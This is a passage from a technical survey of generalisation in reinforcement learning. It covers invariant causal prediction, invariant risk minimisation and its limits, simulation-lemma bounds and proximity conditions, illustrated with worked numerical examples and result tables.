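The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are zero for variables outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^c$ has the same distribution in every context and is independent of the variables in $S^*$, while the distribution of $X^c$ may change in any way. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption in a linear causal model if no context interferes with $Y$ and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

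For every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, the method tests whether one linear relationship, with the same distribution of errors, holds in all contexts. It returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

A small example shows why the last step matters. Suppose rainfall affects a harvest, and the harvest affects sales. Measured as departures from their averages, the harvest equals rainfall plus noise with variance 1, and sales equal the harvest plus noise with variance 1. In region A, rainfall has a variance of 1, and in region B it has a variance of 4. The regions are otherwise the same. With unlimited data, the best linear predictions of the harvest are as follows:

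| Variables used | Best weights in A | Best weights in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 2 | 5 | no |
| rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| sales | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | no |
| rainfall and sales | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Two subsets remain, and rainfall is the only variable they share. The method correctly returns rainfall, even though adding sales would halve the error in both regions.

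If each test wrongly rejects a true relationship with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the method makes no false discoveries, meaning that it returns only variables in $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ survives its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, any variable that appears in all surviving subsets must belong to $S^*$.

An empty answer also satisfies this guarantee. With data from one context, the empty subset always passes, at least in principle, so the method returns nothing. Adding contexts can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify. Peters and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, it can identify all the direct causes if each variable other than the target has a context in which an intervention changes that variable alone. An intervention that fixes a variable must set it to a value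 other than its usual mean. One extra context can also be enough if it changes the noise in all the non-target variables at once, by independent random amounts.

A counterexample from Peters and colleagues shows why the value set by an intervention matters. The target is the sum of two causes plus noise, and the second cause equals the negative of the first plus noise. One context has no intervention, one fixes the first cause at zero, and one fixes the second at zero. Because the two causes partly cancel, the target has the same distribution in all three contexts, provided the noise in both causes has the same distribution. The empty subset then passes the invariance test and the method identifies neither cause, although each varied in some contexts and stayed fixed in another. Such exact cancellation requires a numerical coincidence, and Peters and colleagues expect their method to need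 fewer than one intervention per variable in many practical cases.

### Block MDPs

A policy needs more than a prediction of one quantity, because its actions affect what happens later. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to reinforcement learning. A block MDP has a limited number of hidden states, each of which can produce many observations. By definition, no two hidden states can produce the same observation, so every observation identifies its hidden state.

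In the families Zhang and colleagues study, the contexts share the same hidden states, transition probabilities and rewards, and differ only in how a state produces an observation, as when someone moves a robot's camera or changes the lighting. A policy that depends only on the hidden state is invariant to the context, and this invariance doesn't reduce the reward it can earn. A change of friction or goal falls outside this model because it alters the transitions or the rewards.

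For their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the observation is a list of variables, that the variables at one step are independent of each other given the whole observation at the previous step, and that each context arises from an intervention on a single variable. The agent should keep the variables that affect the reward directly and all those that affect them through earlier steps. They prove that if observations are grouped by these variables, then in every context, observations in the same group have the same expected reward for each action and the same probabilities of leading to each group. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, which determine the later position and angle.

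The algorithm starts from the reward and works backwards:

1. Collect transitions in several training contexts and label each one with its context.
2. Run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target, and keep the variables it returns.
3. Run it again with each of these variables as the target, to find which variables at the previous step caused it.
4. Continue until no new variables appear.

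The published pseudocode would end the search after one round, because it adds each variable to the final set before checking whether it is already there. The accompanying text makes the intended procedure clear. To allow for the repeated tests, the algorithm divides the permitted error probability $\alpha$ by the number of variables.

The algorithm returns exactly the right variables with high probability under the conditions that let Peters and colleagues' method identify all causes. This guarantee can hold with only a few training contexts, where ordinary statistical bounds require many, but the contexts have to differ in the right ways. Like that method, the algorithm has to test every subset of variables, which means more than a million tests for 20 variables. The guarantee covers only linear relationships.

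Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a neural network version for images. One part of the network encodes what the contexts share, and another encodes what is specific to each. The two parts are trained together to predict the next observation, and the shared part is also trained to predict the reward. A classifier learns to identify an image's context from the shared encoding, while the encoder learns to make the classifier uncertain.

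The theory for this version is weaker. Let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ after observing $x$ and then following policy $\pi$, where each further step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor $\gamma$. Let $\bar Q^\pi$ be the value that the learned model predicts. Then

$$|Q^\pi(x,a)-\bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)|\leq\frac{J_R+\gamma LJ_D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J_R$ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, $J_D$ is its largest error in predicting the next encoded state, and $L$ limits how sharply values can change between nearby encodings. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 is enough to allow an error of 1 in the value.

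Each of these errors is the maximum over all observations in all contexts, including the test contexts. Estimating the errors outside the training contexts from training samples requires a further assumption, so the bound alone does not show that a learned encoding will generalise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can become arbitrarily difficult if the contexts have no observations in common.

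### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues wanted a method that would work directly on images, where individual pixels are not meaningful causes. Their example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference is evidence that the link between grass and cows is unstable, and this evidence is lost if the photographs are shuffled together.

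The method, usually known as IRM, learns a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that makes predictions from it. If $R_c$ is the average error in context $c$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{c\in C_{train}}R_c(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_c(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } c\in C_{train}.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every training context, given the representation. For common measures of error, this means the average label for a given value of $\Phi$ must be the same in every training context where that value occurs. The constraint rules out a representation of the landscape but could allow one of the animal's shape. Ordinary training minimises the sum without the constraint.

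IRM is less conservative than Peters and colleagues' method. In the farming example, the best weights on rainfall and sales are 0.5 and 0.5 in both regions, so a predictor that uses both variables meets the constraint. IRM selects it over rainfall alone because its error variance is 0.5 instead of 1. But in a new region where the noise in sales has a variance of 100, the error variance of this predictor rises to 25.25, while that of rainfall alone remains 1. The link between harvests and sales was the same in both training regions, so the training data contained no evidence that it could change. A third training region where this noise had a variance of 4 would have provided that evidence. The best weights there are 0.8 and 0.2, and no linear predictor that gives any weight to sales meets the constraint in all three regions.

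The constrained problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{c\in C_{train}}\left[R_c(\Phi)+\lambda\left|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_c(w\cdot\Phi)\right|^2\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the predictions itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies them. The penalty is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any training context. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

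Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under linear assumptions, an invariance found in training extends to all contexts. The target must be a linear function of some causal variables plus independent noise, and the observations must be a linear mixture of these variables and others. The training contexts must also be diverse enough that each new one rules out a possible solution. For $d$ causal variables and a representation of rank $r$, one that keeps $r$ independent directions, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ contexts. With $d=100$ and $r=50$, that is more than 52. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, but two contexts were often enough in their experiments.

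### How many training contexts IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number for a simple model. Each example has a label of 1 or −1. Some of its features relate to the label in the same way in every context, while $d_e$ other features relate to it differently in different contexts. Both kinds follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the label, and the observation is a function of all the features. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training contexts and knows which context each example came from.

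If this function is linear and the number of training contexts $E$ exceeds the number of changeable features $d_e$, any useful linear solution to the IRM constraint ignores the changeable features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E\leq d_e$ and the average values of the changeable features are linearly independent across contexts, some solution that uses these features meets the constraint and has a lower training error than the best predictor that ignores them. IRM will therefore select a solution that wrongly uses them, even with perfect optimisation. A model with 1,000 changeable features would need 1,001 training contexts to rule this out.

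This can happen with two changeable features. Suppose in one training context, the colour of the background shifts by one unit towards the correct label on average, while its brightness carries no information. In another context, brightness shifts by one unit and colour carries no information. Neither feature is stable, but their sum shifts by one unit in both contexts, so the best weight on the sum is the same in each. IRM cannot distinguish this sum from a real invariance. In a test context where both features shift the other way, the sum will point to the wrong label. A third training context where both features shift by one unit towards the correct label would expose the problem, because their sum would shift by two units.

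For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere. It uses only the stable features when the values of the changeable features fall within certain regions around the training contexts. Outside those regions it uses all the features, as an ordinary classifier would. With 100 changeable features and one choice of region size, it disagrees with the best predictor that uses only the stable features on at most about 4 in every million training examples, so the difference barely affects the penalty. In test contexts far enough from all the training contexts, the constructed predictor almost always agrees with the ordinary classifier, and if the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

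This theorem proves that such a predictor exists and has a tiny penalty. It does not show that training a neural network would produce one, but the predictor's existence is enough to show that a small penalty alone does not prove invariance outside the training contexts. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training contexts covered the whole range of possible contexts, ordinary training could be expected to work just as well.

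### When the practical version misses the invariance

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can fail even when the training contexts contain all the necessary information. They simplified an experiment in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. In their version, the label $Y$ is 1 or −1. The input $X_1$ represents the digit and differs from $Y$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$. The input $X_2$ represents the colour and differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta$ that depends on the context.

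IRM works as intended when $\alpha=0.25$ and the training contexts have $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$. Colour predicts the label more accurately than the digit does in both contexts, so ordinary training relies on colour. The resulting predictor is wrong 90% of the time in a test context with $\beta=0.9$. Both the full and the practical version of IRM rely on the digit and are wrong 25% of the time.

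The result changes when $\alpha=0.1$ and the training contexts have $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$. The digit is now the better input, yet the practical version depends on colour more heavily than ordinary training does. Kamath and colleagues report these squared errors, which they halve by convention:

| Context | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Practical IRM, strict penalty | Always predicting 0 |
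|---|---|---|---|---|
| training, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| training, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| test, $\beta=0.9$ | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The cause is the simplified constraint, which checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. Let $a$ be the prediction when both inputs are 1, and $b$ the prediction when the digit is 1 and the colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The constraint holds for every value of $\beta$ if

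$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2=0.9a-0.1b\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8(b^2-a^2)=b-a.$$

One solution is $a=b=0.8$, which ignores colour. Another is $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$, which uses colour and has the lower training error. Both satisfy the constraint for every $\beta$, so adding training contexts cannot remove the wrong one. Adding them can give the first solution the lower average error, but only if the average $\beta$ in training rises above about 0.28. The full version of IRM would reject the second solution, because a classifier free to treat each prediction separately could improve on it.

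All three learned predictors still choose the same label in this example, because their predictions have the same signs and differ only in confidence. A policy that always took the most likely action would therefore behave identically under all three. The example shows that the practical objective can favour a less invariant predictor, but not that such a predictor must make more wrong decisions.

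The full version also has weaknesses. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of contexts with two inputs that both meet the full constraint, although a predictor may use only one of them. The first input gives an error of 0.47 in every context. The second gives an error of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between contexts from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training contexts, IRM selects the second input, whose error rises towards 0.50 in the worst test contexts, which is no better than always predicting zero.

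With limited data, sampling noise also makes exact invariance unlikely. Kamath and colleagues simulated this noise by changing the probabilities in three training contexts by at most 0.005. With a strict constraint, the practical version then predicted zero for every input. A moderate penalty can tolerate some noise but does not enforce the constraint exactly.

Later work has changed the objective. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) applies IRM, then uses a second principle to remove "spurious invariant features", which keep the same relationship to the label throughout training but not in testing, as sales do in the farming example. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, interpret the IRM penalty as a measure of how much the error varies as the classifier changes. They propose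 a version that uses the absolute size of this variation instead of its square, and set out requirements for it to generalise. These changes may help choose among solutions that the training data can distinguish, but they cannot give the agent in the corridor evidence to separate the door from the lamp, because the two always changed together.

### Matching representations

Another approach is to give the representation the same distribution in every context. The classifier in Zhang and colleagues' neural network version encourages this, because it can't tell contexts apart when their encodings have the same distribution. IRM instead allows the distribution of the representation to change between contexts, as long as the representation's relationship to the label stays the same.

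Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that matching may not be enough for a predictor to work in a new domain. Matching can even raise the error. Suppose turning left is correct in 80% of situations in one context and 30% in another. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any policy that acts on it turns left with the same probability $r$ in both. Its error rate is at least $|0.8-r|$ in the first context and at least $|0.3-r|$ in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.5. This is true even if the original observations make the correct turn obvious, so that a policy without the matching constraint could avoid every mistake.

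Matching distributions can also remove the cause that a learner should keep. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in region A and 4 in region B, so a method that requires identical distributions would reject it. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection with a similar example.

In a block MDP, matching the encoding's distributions across contexts may do no harm. If episodes begin in the same way, a policy that depends only on the hidden state will visit each hidden state with the same frequency in every context. But if the training data come from policies that behave differently in different contexts, as they may, even a perfect encoding of the hidden state would have different distributions. Training the network to match them would then move it away from that encoding.

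### When an invariance extends to new contexts

Kamath and colleagues also asked when an invariance that holds in training will hold in every other context of the same family. They describe each context by one or more numbers, such as the probability $\beta$ that colour and label differ, and let the distribution of the data depend on these numbers.

It is not enough for the data to change gradually as the numbers change. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of contexts, each described by a single number between 0 and 1, in which the data change continuously with that number. Training contexts that include every value below 1/4 still do not identify which predictors are invariant over the whole range, because the data can start changing in a different way after 1/4.

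A stronger assumption, that the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of the context, gives a much better result. An analytic function, such as a polynomial or a sine wave, is determined everywhere by its values on any small interval. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two different training contexts are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant in the full sense of IRM. For the practical version of IRM, Kamath and colleagues' proof needs a continuous range of training contexts.

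The phrase "almost any" matters when a context has more than one factor. Suppose friction and gravity both vary. The theorem applies with probability one if a researcher picks two training contexts by drawing both values at random from continuous ranges. But if the researcher keeps gravity fixed and changes only friction, the pair belongs to a set so small that random draws would almost never land in it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that set.

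## Theorems on how close new contexts must be to the training ones

A policy that has learned an exact invariance can rely on it in any context where it holds, however unfamiliar. Most trained policies are only approximately right, and how much performance they lose in a new context depends on how much it differs from the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues' second condition, that test values be "not far from those in training", therefore needs a measure of distance.

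Factor values on their own are a poor measure of how close two contexts are. Slightly less friction may make a robot slip where it used to stand, while repainting a room may change every pixel in the image and leave the task unchanged. The oldest results compare what happens after the same action in two contexts.

### The Simulation Lemma

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state a version of a classical result known as the Simulation Lemma. Suppose two contexts share the same states and actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and no episode can earn more than 1 in total. Let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference between the two rewards for the same action in the same state. Let $\xi_{tr}$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two contexts give to any set of next states, a measure called total variation distance. If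 $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ are the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ in the two contexts, then

$$|V_1(\pi)-V_2(\pi)|\leq H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr}).$$

If two contexts have identical transitions and their rewards never differ by more than 0.0002, a policy's returns in the two contexts differ by at most 0.01 over a 50-step episode. If the rewards can differ by 0.02, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every return already lies between 0 and 1. No proof could tighten this second bound, since one context could give a reward of 0.02 at every step and the other could give 0.

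The simulation lemma compares one policy in two contexts, but training produces the best policy for the training context, and the test context may have a different best policy. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this at most doubles the loss. If the lemma's bound is 0.01, the best policy for the test context loses at most 0.01 when moved to the training context. The trained policy does at least as well there and loses at most 0.01 when moved to the test context, so it falls short of the best test policy by at most 0.02.

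Lobel and Parr also found that the classical lemma overstates the effect of transitions. Their worst case has two states, like those of a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays on a ledge and nothing once it has fallen. The robot never falls in training, but in the test context it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the ledge is worth 100 in training and about 50.3 in the test. The classical bound for discounted rewards allows a loss of 99. Lobel and Parr's bound allows 49.7, which is exactly what the robot loses, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

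The older proof adds 1% of misplaced probability at each step, reaching 200% after 200 steps. But a robot that has fallen cannot fall again, and after 200 steps it still has a 13% chance of being on the ledge. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two contexts agree, and at least a fraction $1-\xi_{tr}$ of that share remains after each step.

For an episode of 50 steps with $\xi_{tr}=0.02$, Malik and colleagues' version again gives a bound of 1. Lobel and Parr's reasoning gives 0.36 if no single step can earn more than a fiftieth of the total reward, and 0.63 if the whole reward comes at the last step. So even the best possible bound allows a large loss when the differences per step are around $1/H$. By this measure, being "not far" from the training contexts guarantees much only if the differences are much smaller than $1/H$, so longer tasks require closer contexts.

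### A shared policy that is hard to find

Contexts often have more in common than similar rewards and transitions. Malik and colleagues asked whether knowing that a single policy works in all of them would help. They define two conditions, both requiring the contexts to share states and actions and to differ by at most $\xi_r$ in rewards and $\xi_{tr}$ in transitions.

Weak Proximity adds that some policy $\pi^*$ comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return in every context, starting from the initial state $s_0$:

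$$V_c^{s_0}(\pi^*)\geq\max_{\pi'}V_c^{s_0}(\pi')-\alpha\quad\text{for every context } c.$$

Strong Proximity requires the same policy to come within $\alpha$ of the best from every state $s$, including states it would never reach on its own.

Weak Proximity turns out to be too weak. Malik and colleagues construct a family of contexts with identical deterministic transitions, rewards that differ by an amount of order $1/H$, and a shared policy that is perfectly optimal ($\alpha=0$). They make the agent's job easier in other ways too. It can draw as many contexts as it likes for free and query the outcome of any action in any state without having to travel there. It can also solve any single context in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with $H$. Still, they state that any algorithm needs at least a constant multiple of

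$$\min\{|A|^H,2^d\}$$

queries to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. (By "the best" they mean the best linear policy, which picks the action with the highest weighted sum of features. In their construction, the shared optimal policy can take this form.)

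The construction resembles a hotel with a vast number of identical wings. Each night is a context, and one room in every wing holds a prize. In one wing, the prize is always in the same room. In all the others, the prizes share a room number that changes from night to night. A guest can find a prize on any given night by searching any wing, so each context is easy to solve, but that room will probably be empty the next night. To find the one room that has a prize every night, the guest has to compare wings.

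In the mathematical version, the agent moves down a tree of choices. The branches halfway down are the wings, and small rewards mark the last part of the path to each prize. The path to the shared final state always earns 1, while a path to any other final state has an average return of at most $2/H$.

With two actions and 50 steps, $|A|^H$ is about $10^{15}$, but the printed proof appears to support a smaller number. The tree has only $2^{H/2-1}$ wings, about 17 million in this example, and a guest who has learned tonight's room number can usually rule out a wing by looking in one room. The effort needed to find the shared policy would then grow like $2^{H/2}$ instead of $2^H$, which is still exponential, so the conclusion still holds.

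Malik and colleagues obtain the same bound when rewards are identical and transitions differ by an amount of order $1/H$. In that version, the second half of the episode is a corridor, and in most corridors each step has a $10/H$ chance of dropping the agent into a worthless state. With $H=50$, an agent that walks 25 such steps reaches the end about 0.4% of the time. Some practice in the test context helps little, because the agent can solve it faster than an untrained agent only if it made exponentially many queries in training.

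The theorem concerns how hard it is, in the worst case, to find a policy that generalises perfectly, which is assumed to exist. It doesn't involve extrapolation, because the training and test contexts come from one distribution and any two of them are close by the measure in the Simulation Lemma. In the corridor with two lamps, by contrast, no number of queries in the training contexts could have revealed the correct turn in the others.

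### When the search becomes affordable

Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a good policy at a polynomial cost, provided that all contexts share the same deterministic transitions. It needs a way to estimate the best return obtainable from a given state in a given context, with an error of at most $\beta$. Ordinary training in that context could supply the estimate. The algorithm then fixes one action at a time:

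1. Draw $n$ contexts from the distribution.
2. In each context, replay the actions chosen so far. Because the transitions are deterministic and shared, this leads to the same state every time.
3. Try each available action there. Add its immediate reward to the estimated best return from the state that follows.
4. Average these totals over the $n$ contexts, keep the action with the highest average, and repeat for the next step.

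With

$$n=\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

contexts per step, the average return of the resulting policy is within $\epsilon+3\alpha H+3\beta H$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 50 steps, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means about 2.1 million contexts for each step and 104 million altogether. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the shared policy is imperfect. With $\alpha=0.001$, the term $3\alpha H$ is 0.15. With $\alpha=0.01$ it is 1.5, more than the largest possible return.

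The hotel shows why the stronger condition matters. In the lobby, the algorithm would estimate the best return available in each wing. Every wing contains a prize every night, so the estimates would all average 1 and the algorithm could not use them to pick out the right one. But collecting those prizes would take a different policy each night. Strong Proximity rules this out by requiring one policy to do nearly as well as possible from inside every wing, every night.

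This guarantee does not depend on the reward difference $\xi_r$, so rewards may differ between contexts by any amount, as long as one policy remains nearly optimal from every state. The contexts therefore do not need to be close in the sense of the Simulation Lemma, and in the hotel example such closeness, with differences of order $1/H$, was not enough. Malik and colleagues conclude that a condition both necessary and sufficient for efficient generalisation probably lies between Weak and Strong Proximity, unless each context is even easier to solve than they assumed.

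Their positive theorem covers very few of the problems in this field. It excludes changes of friction or gravity, and most changes of layout in Procgen, because these alter the transitions. The policy it produces is a fixed list of $H$ actions, which an agent can follow without using its observations. Malik and colleagues describe the setting as a toy one.

### Contexts that vary smoothly

Total variation distance also ignores how similar two different states are. If a small change in friction makes a box stop one millimetre further along the floor in a deterministic simulator, the distance is 1, the same as if the box had stopped ten metres further. Repainting a room also gives a distance of 1 if the state is an image. Malik and colleagues give the example of road signs that look different in different countries. Their positive theorem might apply if a known function translated each sign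 into its meaning, but such a function usually has to be learned, which again requires identifying which factors matter. Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, which combine differences in rewards and transitions and can compare environments whose states have nothing in common.

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A box that stops a millimetre further along is then a millimetre away. Let $\delta_R$ be the largest difference in reward between two contexts and $\delta_T$ the largest Wasserstein distance between their next states. For a policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, they prove that the values of any action in any state differ by at most

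$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\delta_R+\frac{\gamma(1+L_\pi)\,\delta_T\,\|R\|}{1-\gamma\max(1,L_T(1+L_\pi))}\right).$$

The constant $L_\pi$ limits how sharply the policy's actions change from one state to a nearby one, $L_T$ does the same for the next state, and $\|R\|$ limits the size and steepness of the rewards.

The bound requires $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1 in both contexts. Small differences between similar contexts can grow at each step, so the discount must reduce the weight of later rewards faster than the differences grow. When $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ are both 1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. Researchers commonly use values of $\gamma$ close to 1, for which the condition often fails and the theorem gives no bound.

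Chapman and colleagues want to train an agent in a single context and still prepare it for nearby ones. They assume that the agent observes the context, that rewards and transitions change smoothly with it, and that the agent also receives the rates of change (derivatives). These may come from the equations of motion or from a simulator that can compute them. The derivatives provide information missing from the training data, because an agent that always trains at the same friction cannot learn from experience what changing the friction would do.

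Their method replaces the unknown contexts with straight-line approximations around the training context. For the box of unit mass, the required force is $f\times g$. Around friction 1 and gravity 1, the straight-line approximation is $1+(f-1)+(g-1)$, or $f+g-1$. This is the wrong rule that an agent could learn when friction and gravity never changed together, and its error is $(f-1)(g-1)$:

| Test context (friction, gravity) | Distance from (1, 1) | Force needed | Approximation | Error |
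|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Chapman and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the values computed from the approximation differ from the true ones by at most a constant times the squared distance from the training context, so doubling the distance quadruples the bound. The constant depends on how sharply rewards and transitions curve as the context changes. If the values differ by less than $\delta$ for all sufficiently smooth policies, and a smooth policy can come within $\epsilon$ of the best in the true context, then a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the approximation is within $2\delta+2\epsilon$ of the best in the true context.

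An alternative, which Modi and colleagues studied in 2018, is to spread training contexts across the whole range and reuse the policy from a nearby one. The error from reuse shrinks only in proportion to the distance between the two contexts. If the constants in both methods' error formulas are 1, an error of 0.01 requires a training context within 0.01 of each test context for plain reuse, but only within 0.1 for the straight-line method. For a factor that ranges from 0 to 1, plain reuse therefore needs 50 training contexts and the straight-line method needs 5. With four such factors, and distance measured by the factor that differs most, the numbers rise to 6.25 million and 625.

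Chapman and colleagues first checked the squared error in a small grid world where the agent may slip off a cliff. They computed the values exactly and found the predicted slope of about 2 on a logarithmic plot. They then trained neural networks on simulated control tasks, using the derivatives to turn each recorded transition into one from a context up to 0.1 away. They compared these networks with some trained only in the original context and others trained with domain randomisation over the same neighbourhood.

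On a pendulum task, the new method and domain randomisation both beat plain training as gravity and the target torque varied. On a task where a simulated cheetah must run at a given speed, both did nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as in the training context, while plain training got worse. But plain training did best for cheetah target speeds above 2.6, for pendulums with a mass above about 1.6, and on a cart-and-pole task when gravity changed. Chapman and colleagues point out that the gravity values in the cart-and-pole task lay far outside the neighbourhood of 0.1. Their theorems give no reason to expect an advantage at such distances, because the bound on the error grows with the square of the distance.

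### Putting a price on distance

Engineers who can choose where to train may need only a rough forecast of how performance falls with distance. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it falls in a straight line. If a policy trains in context $x$ and then acts in context $x'$, they estimate its generalisation gap as

$$\theta|x-x'|,$$

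where $\theta$ is a fixed loss per unit of distance. They based this assumption on plots of performance, which they concede are not strictly linear.

Suppose that contexts range evenly from 0 to 10, and that a policy always scores 1 where it trained and loses $\theta = 0.1$ for each unit of distance from there. A policy trained at 0 averages 0.5 over the whole range, while one trained at 5 averages 0.75. Two policies trained at 2.5 and 7.5 average 0.875 if the better one is used in each context. In practice, training goes better in some contexts than in others, so the method also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The method next trains in the context where an optimistic estimate of the new policy's score, minus the loss from distance, gives the largest average improvement over the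 existing policies.

Cho and colleagues measure how good these choices are by regret, the total amount by which $K$ choices fall short of the best choice available at each step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\sqrt{K C_1\beta_K\gamma_K},$$

where $C_1$ is a constant and, for a common type of Gaussian process, $\beta_K$ and $\gamma_K$ grow only logarithmically. The average regret per choice therefore approaches zero. A second bound is tighter if the method can rule out part of the range as it goes. If the share of contexts still worth considering falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ choices, $\log K$ replaces $K$. These bounds concern the choice of training contexts. They do not establish that performance really falls in a straight line, or that any policy will do well in a new context.

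In tests from 2024, Cho and colleagues varied one factor at a time in ten traffic problems and twelve physical control problems. In the control problems, the factor ranged from a tenth of its default value to ten times that value. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Policies trained | Traffic | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all contexts | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
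| A separate policy for each context | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| Training contexts chosen by distance alone | 15 | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| Training contexts chosen at random | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Model-Based Transfer Learning | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Choice with full knowledge of all results | 15, chosen from all | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The method beat random choice by only about 0.01 in each group, and distance alone was no better than random. Most of the improvement over the first two rows came from having 15 policies and using whichever scored best in each context. Choosing the best policy this way uses returns from the target contexts, so the scores do not measure zero-shot generalisation in the strict sense. The averages also include the contexts in which the 15 policies trained.

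Reinforcement learning sometimes fails to find a good policy even when the distance between training and test contexts is zero. When gravity varied for the simulated cheetah, separate policies averaged 0.67 in the contexts where they had trained, while the best of the 15 policies averaged 0.93, although most of the contexts were new to them. Chapman and colleagues found in 2025 that the ranking of training methods can reverse as contexts move further from the training ones, so a comparison at one distance may not hold at another.

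Cho and colleagues designed their method for a single factor. Assuming a fixed loss per unit of distance from training is harder to justify when two factors vary. In the box example, the wrong rule's error depends on how friction and gravity change together, so the rule made very different errors in two contexts almost equally far from training.

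## Analyses of what invariance leaves out: adapting and acting under uncertainty

Invariance does not help with a factor such as friction, which changes the right action. The agent must either observe such a factor or infer it. Invariance also does not help when the agent does not know what its observations imply about the right action. This can happen even when a new context comes from the same distribution as the training contexts and the agent can see everything that matters.

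### One best policy for every context

In their workshop paper *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed that every benchmark for generalisation should have a single policy that is optimal in all the training and test contexts. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically because each input has a fixed answer, so some function gives the best answer to every input. In reinforcement learning, two contexts can look the same but call for different actions, in which case no such policy exists.

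Painting CoinRun's levels with different textures is consistent with the principle, because the best action stays the same. Changing gravity or friction in a simulated robot often violates it. The robot usually observes its joints' positions and velocities at one instant, while gravity and friction affect how those velocities change. A policy that acts only on the current observation must therefore respond to the same observation in the same way in low gravity as in high gravity. Varying gravity or friction has turned the MDP into a partially observed one, or POMDP, in which the observation leaves out part of the state.

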